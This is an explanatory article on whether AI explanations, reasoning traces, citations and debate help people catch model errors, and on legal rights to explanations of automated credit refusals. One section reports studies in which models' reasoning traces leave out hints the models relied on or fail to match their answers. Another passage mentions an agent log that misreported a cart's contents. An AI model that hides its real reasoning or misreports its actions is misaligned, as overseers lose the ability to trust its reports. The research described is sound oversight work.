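Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such methods in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. Suppose a delay leads users to reject 4 more wrong decisions and 4 more right ones. If each rejection produces the opposite answer, accuracy stays the same. The delay is then worth having only if accepting a wrong decision does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would when a mail filter hides bills.

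In the third apartment experiment, people answered first, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse than the rest. This suggests that answering first may help, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to answer first or second within one experiment. The third experiment also had a shorter training phase than the first two, and people did not guess the model's estimates, so any of these changes could have contributed.

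Forcing people to think also takes time and effort, and Fok and Weld note that it can make them less satisfied with the system. People who must answer first do the whole task without help, which removes much of the reason for having an AI. A doctor might accept this for a few difficult patients a day, but it would be impractical to sort every email before seeing the spam filter's results. People may also become attached to their first answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, where everyone answered first, people mostly kept their answers even when the AI was right and they were wrong.

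Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest changes that would take less effort, but didn't test them in use. A system could hide its coefficients until somebody asks for them, or train a second model to warn users about unusual cases. Users could then focus their extra checking on cases such as the three-bathroom apartment and deal with ordinary ones quickly. The system would still miss errors in cases the second model didn't flag.

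Another option is for the AI to give evidence for and against several answers, such as pneumonia and heart failure, without recommending one. This removes the recommendation that people might accept too easily, but it gives them more to read, and they lose the AI's judgement when it would have been right and they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping the recommendation but supporting it with information that doctors already know how to judge, such as references to medical studies. A doctor can look up a study and see whether it applies to the patient, which is much harder to do with a coloured patch on an X-ray.

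## Do explanations and displayed reasoning help people catch errors by language models?

A language model can give a doctor advice along with references and reasons, whereas most prediction models need a separate tool such as LIME to explain their output. The language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and its prose is equally fluent whether or not the answer is right. If it has misread a contract, its explanation will probably repeat the misreading.

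Written explanations, however, contain claims that a user can look up. How easily users find an error depends partly on which text they see.

### Traces, summaries, justifications and sources

Suppose an AI assistant says that a contract ends on 31 March, but clause 12 extends it to 31 May. The answer might come with any of four things.

| | What it is | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The text the model generated before its answer | "It began on 1 April and lasts a year, so 31 March. Clause 12 mentions an extension to May, but that may only cover the car park. I'll say March." |
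| Summary | A shorter version of the trace, often by another model | "Worked out the end date from the start date and length of the contract." |
| Justification | An argument for the answer, written afterwards | "The contract ends on 31 March because it began on 1 April and runs for twelve months." |
| Cited source | A reference to a text outside the answer | A link to clause 12 |

The trace gives the user a reason to doubt the answer because it mentions the extension to May, which the summary leaves out. The justification can't have influenced the answer, and it supports only March. The link leads to the right date if the user opens it.

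Companies decide whether users see a model's full reasoning trace or only a summary. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek shows the full trace of its R1 model. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had deliberately recruited people with a lot of experience of reasoning models.

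### Eight exam answers

*Evaluating the False Trust* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compares several of these explanations directly. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

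Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed payment. The researchers picked the questions so that half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw one addition, which was R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

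The paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted, and the share of accepted answers that were right (the *precision*). Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

right answers accepted × (1 − precision) / precision

For people who saw only the answers, this is 60.9% × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
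|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(Another table in the paper states the acceptance rates outright, and they differ from these by about a point.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications were "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. If two groups were equally inclined to accept wrong answers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about

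√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, and more if some people accept nearly everything. Arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 6 or 7 points compared with the answer alone. The other explanations changed it by 5 points or less. This is weak evidence that any of them affected how many errors people caught.

The trace raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. If that effect is real, the trace was informative, because it hardly raised the acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw the trace made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides, but it didn't help them catch R1's mistakes.

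The paper's introduction also states that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the paper's results, this share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% with the trace and 44% with the justification.

People's opinions were a poor indicator of where the explanations came from. Participants said that 83% of the justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But R1 generated the traces while working out its answers, whereas the justifications came from a different model that was instructed to argue that the answer was right.

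People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and only 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were more often correct when they found it unhelpful (67%, against 56%). Perhaps R1's reasoning was more confusing on the questions it got wrong. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. If so, a confusing trace might be a useful warning that a tidy summary would remove.

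### Explanations, links and contradictions

A larger experiment tested explanations and sources separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of an imaginary AI called Theta. One question was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

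The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

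Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening a link, people gave a wrong answer in most of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

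Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Some participants told Kim and colleagues that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but rated answers with five no higher than answers with one. They rated answers with randomly chosen citations lower than answers with valid ones, so they weren't responding only to the presence of a citation.

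Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

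Here the content of the explanation exposed the error to anyone who did simple arithmetic, but most people still accepted the answer. The evidence is limited to three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

### Evidence on the same screen

If people rarely follow links, a system could put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that did this. A mid-sized language model judged whether eight claims were true, and was wrong about half of them. The 208 participants decided for each claim whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". Without leaving the page, they could all open two documents that the AI had used.

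One group saw only the AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. A second group also read the AI's reasons for the verdict, and a third also read why the AI was certain or uncertain.

| What people could read besides the documents | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
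| Verdict and percentage only | 73% | 36% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The prose did lead people to read less of the evidence. In the group without it, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. But the groups with prose didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts, so explanations in prose don't always cause overreliance.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had used to build it. The documents showed that this distorted a quotation. The original said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Anyone who read this could judge the claim. The explanation of the AI's uncertainty instead listed scraps of text, such as "expended to", that matched the wording of the claim. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

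Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a far wider gap than in the experiments with exam answers and with Theta. The experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to this, because every group had them. A better test would include a group without documents. Participants could also turn down a verdict by asking for more research, without committing themselves to a different answer.

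Convenience probably explains why people read so much. Nearly two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Warren and colleagues point out that their participants, unlike Theta's users, didn't have to leave the task. The instructions also told them to assess the AI, which people don't always set out to do when they ask a chatbot a question.

Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, and some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. A false document full of precise numbers might have convinced them.

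### Do tidier steps make mistakes easier to find?

Reasoning traces can be long and repetitive, so designers have tried to organise them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided solutions to maths word problems into steps, each stating a goal, the facts it relied on and a result. Users could click a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment, about half of the 80 participants saw this format and the rest saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person judged four answers, two of them wrong.

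People rated the structured format as more useful than ordinary reasoning (5.8 out of 7, against 5.4) and easier to use. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that the format did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the clearer layout.

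Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch between the formats people liked and those that helped them find errors. They took correct solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 model, added one mistake to some of them, and asked 50 people to find it. The table shows three of the six formats they tested.

| Format | Found the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Liked this format best |
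|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but that format produced the most false alarms. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The planted mistakes were wrong calculations or false premises in a single step. A language model's own mistakes can be harder to locate, for instance when the model misunderstands the question and then reasons correctly from there.

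Traces matter more when an AI acts on a user's behalf, because the user may not have watched it work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using an AI agent that browses websites and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first of three small studies, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Its final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart in the browser held only two.

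People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price. The researchers compared three designs, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

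### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers have tested whether a model's reasoning trace faithfully records how the model reached its answer, with mixed results. Readers can easily assume that it does, because the trace appears before the answer.

In one test, researchers include a hint about the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, though they were more faithful than models not trained for reasoning. A user could give a hint by accident. Someone who writes "I think the contract ends in March, can you check?" might get the answer "March" and a trace that omits the suggestion, and would then take the answer as independent confirmation.

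Other researchers edit a model's reasoning trace and check whether its answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every correct step of a maths solution but changed the final sentence to state a wrong answer. Mistral-7B, a small model, then gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, and the larger Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a similar test on questions with supporting documents. When the researchers wrote a wrong conclusion into the trace, four models repeated it in 28% to 42% of cases, even though they still had the right evidence.

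These models often followed the stated conclusion instead of the steps meant to support it. The tests used fairly small models and altered traces, so they don't show how often a large assistant's answer doesn't match its reasoning in ordinary use.

Unedited traces can have the same problem. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces from models that had miscounted the items in a list. In 434 of them (62%), the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contradicted the answer, and in others the model accepted a number that had appeared before any counting began. A user who noticed this would have good reason to recount the items, but not proof that the answer was wrong, because 30 of 80 correct answers to especially long counting problems also came without any real counting.

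*ReasoningFlow* (2026) adds that most of the wrong steps in the traces it analysed played no part in the final answer. Models often try an approach, make a mistake and abandon it.

Faithfulness matters less if the trace contains a complete proof that the user can check, such as a valid path through Fok and Weld's maze. But it matters a great deal if the user skims the steps and concludes that the model has worked carefully, because the user is then treating the trace as evidence about the model.

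### When the model knows more than its user

The argument for explanations depends on users having relevant knowledge that the system lacks. A language model may contain more knowledge of physics, law and medicine than most of its users have, so they can seldom catch its mistakes by checking its reasons against their own general knowledge.

Users still know things about their own lives, such as who repaired their roof or what they agreed to by phone. If the explanation states what the assistant has assumed, they can correct any wrong assumptions. They can also check some answers they couldn't have produced, for example by reading clause 12 or dividing 213 million by 430 million.

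A second AI can also look for problems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs argued opposite sides than after one AI argued for a randomly chosen side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for human judges.

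Debate gives people objections they might not have thought of, but they still have to decide which side is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looked at how people explained their verdicts on short mystery stories. In 196 cases, one debater used an argument designed to exploit a common bias, and people sided with that debater 62% of the time.

Skilled people can do well with an AI that knows more than they do. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams. Each team answered a question, saw the answers of two AIs with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 78%. Teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one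 only 1.7% of the time.

Explanations seem to have contributed little to the teams' revisions. A researcher who watched recordings of the games judged that an explanation was the deciding factor in 4% of revisions, agreement between the AIs in 55%, and the players' own knowledge in 35%. An AI's agreement with a team could also mislead the players. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

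The researchers also looked for features of explanations that were associated with right answers. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs, but players were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question were more likely both to accompany right answers and to be chosen by players. Players could check those references against the question even if they didn't know the answer.

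Users might also judge a model by its mistakes on tasks they understand. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Bidding less after seeing a poor record may be sensible, but it doesn't help the user identify which of the next answers will be wrong.

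As models improve, there are also fewer errors for a warning to catch and more right answers for it to put in doubt. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the exam experiment, but the AI was right 90 times out of 100 instead of 50. With the full trace, they would accept 5.5 wrong answers and reject 21.6 right ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept 4.7 wrong answers and reject 29.1 right ones. Compared with the trace, the arguments would lead people to accept 0.8 fewer wrong answers but reject 7.5 more right ones.

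People who knew the AI was this reliable would probably reject fewer of its answers, so showing both sides might do less harm than these rates suggest. At these rates, though, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a contract deadline or a drug dose, but probably not of a trivia question.

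## What can users do about an error once an explanation has revealed it?

A user who finds a roofer's bill in the junk folder can pay it, but the spam filter will hide the next one too unless the user changes what the filter has learned. Someone whose loan application was rejected usually can't change the lender's model, so they have to persuade the lender, or whoever supplied its data, to correct the mistake.

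### Correcting the reason instead of the answer

Users usually correct a mail filter by moving a message to the right folder. This gives the filter the right answer but not the reason for it, so it may learn the wrong rule. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's messages about hockey in her "sports" folder. If she moves one there, the program may classify all of Bob's messages as sports.

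In *explanatory debugging*, the system explains its prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype called EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It works like this:

1. The user selects a message and sees which words counted towards each folder, with stronger evidence in larger type. The program also shows how many messages each folder holds, because this affects its prediction.
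2. The user opens a list of every word the program uses. Each word has a bar for each folder, and the user can drag a bar up or down, add a word or remove one.
3. The program recalculates all its predictions. Arrows show where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that have changed folder.
4. If the change made things worse, the user can undo it.

The bars work because the model is simple. It estimates how common each word is in each folder:

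P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F for all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages. The allowance p is normally 1, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Raising a bar increases p, as if the word had appeared more often in the folder. To compare two folders, the program multiplies the probabilities of the message's words in each folder, then multiplies the result by that folder's share of the training messages.

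Suppose a filter uses ten words to sort mail into "bills" and "junk". Each folder has five training messages, in which the ten words appear 40 times in total. "Roof" appears once in each folder, while "payment" appears 5 times in bills and 11 times in junk. A new message contains each of the two words once. The user could either label it as a bill or raise the bar for "roof" in bills, changing p from 1 to 7.

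| | "Roof": bills ÷ junk | "Payment": bills ÷ junk | Chance that a message like this is a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| One label | 1.44 | 0.56 | 49% |
| Higher bar for "roof" | 3.57 | 0.45 | 61% |

After one label, the filter would still put the next such message in junk, though only just. It would also treat "payment" as weaker evidence of junk, which the user may not have wanted. Raising the bar for "roof" instead moves the message to the right folder and makes "payment" slightly stronger evidence of junk.

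Kulesza and colleagues base the method on two principles. The first, *explainability*, is that an explanation should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. The second, *correctability*, is that users should be able to act on the explanation directly and undo their changes, and that the system should always apply their corrections and show the effect of each one, however small. A complete explanation is hard to keep short when a model uses thousands of words. EluciDebug therefore starts with only ten, because the researchers had found in tests that it was no more accurate with fifty.

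### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

The researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program sorted online posts into hockey and baseball, starting with five labelled examples of each and 1,185 unlabelled posts. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label posts.

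The researchers measured accuracy by the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of posts the program put in a category that belonged there, and recall is the share of posts belonging there that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Average per person | Labels only | Explanatory debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 182 | 47 |
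| Words added, removed or adjusted | Not possible | 61 |
| Final F1 score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Explanatory debugging raised users' understanding by 52% and made each correction about twice as effective. But people who used it made only about 108 corrections in half an hour, compared with 182 in the group without it. Both groups appear from the figures to have started with an F1 score of about 0.48, which would make the total gain only about a quarter larger with explanatory debugging.

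The 52% may also overstate how much people had learned. To measure understanding, the researchers asked how the program would sort new messages and why. During this test, the people who had used the full program could consult a list of important words like the one in EluciDebug. Most of their advantage came from recognising words with no obvious connection to the topic. Even with explanations, most people failed every question about the effect of folder size.

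Labelling alone did better when the researchers later retrained the models using every word in the labelled posts. The models of people who had only labelled posts then had an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the others. These people had supplied almost four times as many labels. Labelling may be the better method for a user with plenty of messages and the patience to label them, but changing the words is more practical for Alice, who has only a few messages from Bob.

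### Why did this work when other explanations failed?

The people who priced New York apartments also saw a simple model's weights, but they became worse at correcting its largest mistake. Several differences might explain why EluciDebug's users did better.

EluciDebug's explanation described the model exactly, and users could change the model by changing the explanation. With a post-hoc tool such as LIME, crossing out a highlighted word would change only a description of the model, and somebody would still have to work out how to change the model itself. The subject was also familiar. Many people know that "goalie" is a hockey word, but few know how much an extra bathroom adds to the price of a small apartment.

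EluciDebug's users also worked with one model for half an hour and saw the result of each change immediately. If adding a word sent twenty posts to the wrong folder, they could notice and undo it. Their whole task was to improve the model, while the people pricing apartments had a different job.

These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. It also didn't separate the effect of seeing the explanation from that of being able to change it, because one group could do both and the other could do neither. Perhaps people would have done nearly as well with a plain box for entering important words. Kulesza and colleagues also left open whether the method would suit other kinds of model. Users couldn't usefully adjust the billions of numbers in a large language model by hand.

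Users also need to know what kind of fault they are repairing. If the filter hid the roofer's bill because the address book had failed to load, the right repair is to reload the address book. Lowering the weight for unknown senders would let the bill through, but it would also let in more fake invoices.

### Practice at finding mistakes

If correcting explanations teaches people how a system works, it might also teach them when to reject its advice. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with LIME highlighting and could change their own. Everyone judged ten reviews, did eight practice reviews and then judged ten more. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten.

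During practice, 177 of the participants did a debugging exercise in which they adjusted the highlighting where they thought it was wrong and said whether the AI's answer was right. The program then showed them the correct answer and the highlights they had failed to correct. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without any feedback.

| People who practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
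| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the practice, people were less willing to accept the AI's good advice and no better at resisting its bad advice.

One possible cause is that the AI was wrong in half of the practice reviews, which made it look much worse than it was. But people's estimates of its accuracy hardly changed. They put it at about 60% both before and after the practice, when the true figure was 80%. He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression was partly responsible, because reliance fell most clearly among people who saw the AI's worst cases first, but the differences between the groups who saw the cases in different orders weren't statistically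 significant.

The practice may not have caused the decline. Of the changes in the table, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and the changes in the debugging groups didn't differ significantly from those in the group without feedback. Participants took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so some of them may just have been tired.

These results don't contradict those of Kulesza and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues tested the model that EluciDebug's users had repaired. The hotel-review experiment tested the people themselves, whose corrections to the highlights on screen did not change the AI. The reviews were also much harder to judge than posts about hockey. The feedback might tell someone that "Monaco" should have been neutral, but this would be little help with a review of a different hotel.

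### Refused credit in the United States

A person refused a loan can't adjust the bank's model. But in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. The lender must either send the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be ones it actually used, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation is unlawful.

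The explanation can still be very short. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether the lender thought it too short.

Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to list. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. Both groups average 25 for income, but for payment history people who only just passed average 30 and all applicants average 40. The larger shortfall is then income under the first method (15 points against 10) and payment history under the second (20 points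 against 15). A lender that listed only one reason could lawfully give either, but if the applicant's payment history contained a wrong entry, only the second reason would lead them to it.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes the notice much more useful. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. After a dispute, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything wrong or anything it can't verify. The applicant may still have to apply for the loan again.

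Such mistakes are common. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports from the three main agencies with an expert's help and dispute what they thought was wrong.

| Out of 1,001 people | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their credit | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
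| Had their credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

This is good evidence that ordinary people can find wrong inputs when they see the whole record, because they know which debts are theirs. It is weaker evidence for the notices, because the participants weren't responding to a refusal and had help reading the reports. Disputes also don't always settle the matter. In the Commission's 2015 follow-up, 84 of the 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour still believed that at least one entry was wrong.

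### The logic involved

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. If a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In many such cases they can contest the decision and have a human review it. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so these rights can also apply to the company that calculates the score.

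Lawyers long disagreed about what "the logic involved" meant. The court gave an answer in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how the company had reached that result, and the dispute went through Austria's data protection authority and two Austrian courts before reaching the court in Luxembourg.

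The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in terms she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could instead tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

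A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official might therefore be able to inspect a model that the person can't.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds another right for people affected by certain "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the high-risk category includes AI for judging creditworthiness. Under Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

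Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI's output. If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan, the refusal could fall outside the GDPR rule but within Article 86. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect, "in the shadow" of the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer federation, takes a more ambitious view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), where it insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

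As of December 2026, it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. That summer's amending law, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this date but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit models as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have nothing to apply to before then. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows both dates.

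Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when those rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit model from 2026 could therefore remain outside the Act, leaving its customers without the right to an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

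### One refusal under three laws

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan for two bad reasons. One is a wrong input, a late payment on the applicant's credit record that belongs to somebody else with the same name. The other is a systematic fault in the model, which marks down anyone who has moved house in the past year, although recent movers repay as reliably as other people.

| | US notice | GDPR | Article 86 |
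|---|---|---|---|
| Object of explanation | The main reasons for one decision, and where to find the credit record | How the company used this person's data, and the data itself | The AI's part in the procedure, and the main elements of one decision |
| What the applicant might read | "Late payment. Length of residence. Report supplied by Agency A." | "Without the late payment in March, you would have passed." | "Our officer relied mainly on your credit score, which reflects your payment history." |
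| Can they find the wrong payment? | Yes, by ordering the report | Yes, from the explanation or the data | Perhaps, if they ask to see their payment history |
| Can they find the fault about moving house? | They may suspect it | Only if the company mentions it | Probably not |

All three could help with the wrong payment, because the applicant knows that it wasn't theirs. The Article 86 explanation is the least helpful, since the bank could accurately describe the officer's part in the decision without mentioning any particular entry. An applicant in the EU would benefit from requesting their data at the same time.

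The fault about moving house is much harder to find. The applicant can learn from the reason "length of residence" that the model uses this factor, but cannot tell from their own circumstances whether recent movers are worse at repaying loans. The bank could check its past loans, or a regulator could make it do so. A consumer group could collect several hundred refusals and count how often a recent move was among the reasons, but it would still need the bank's repayment records to show that the model was wrong.
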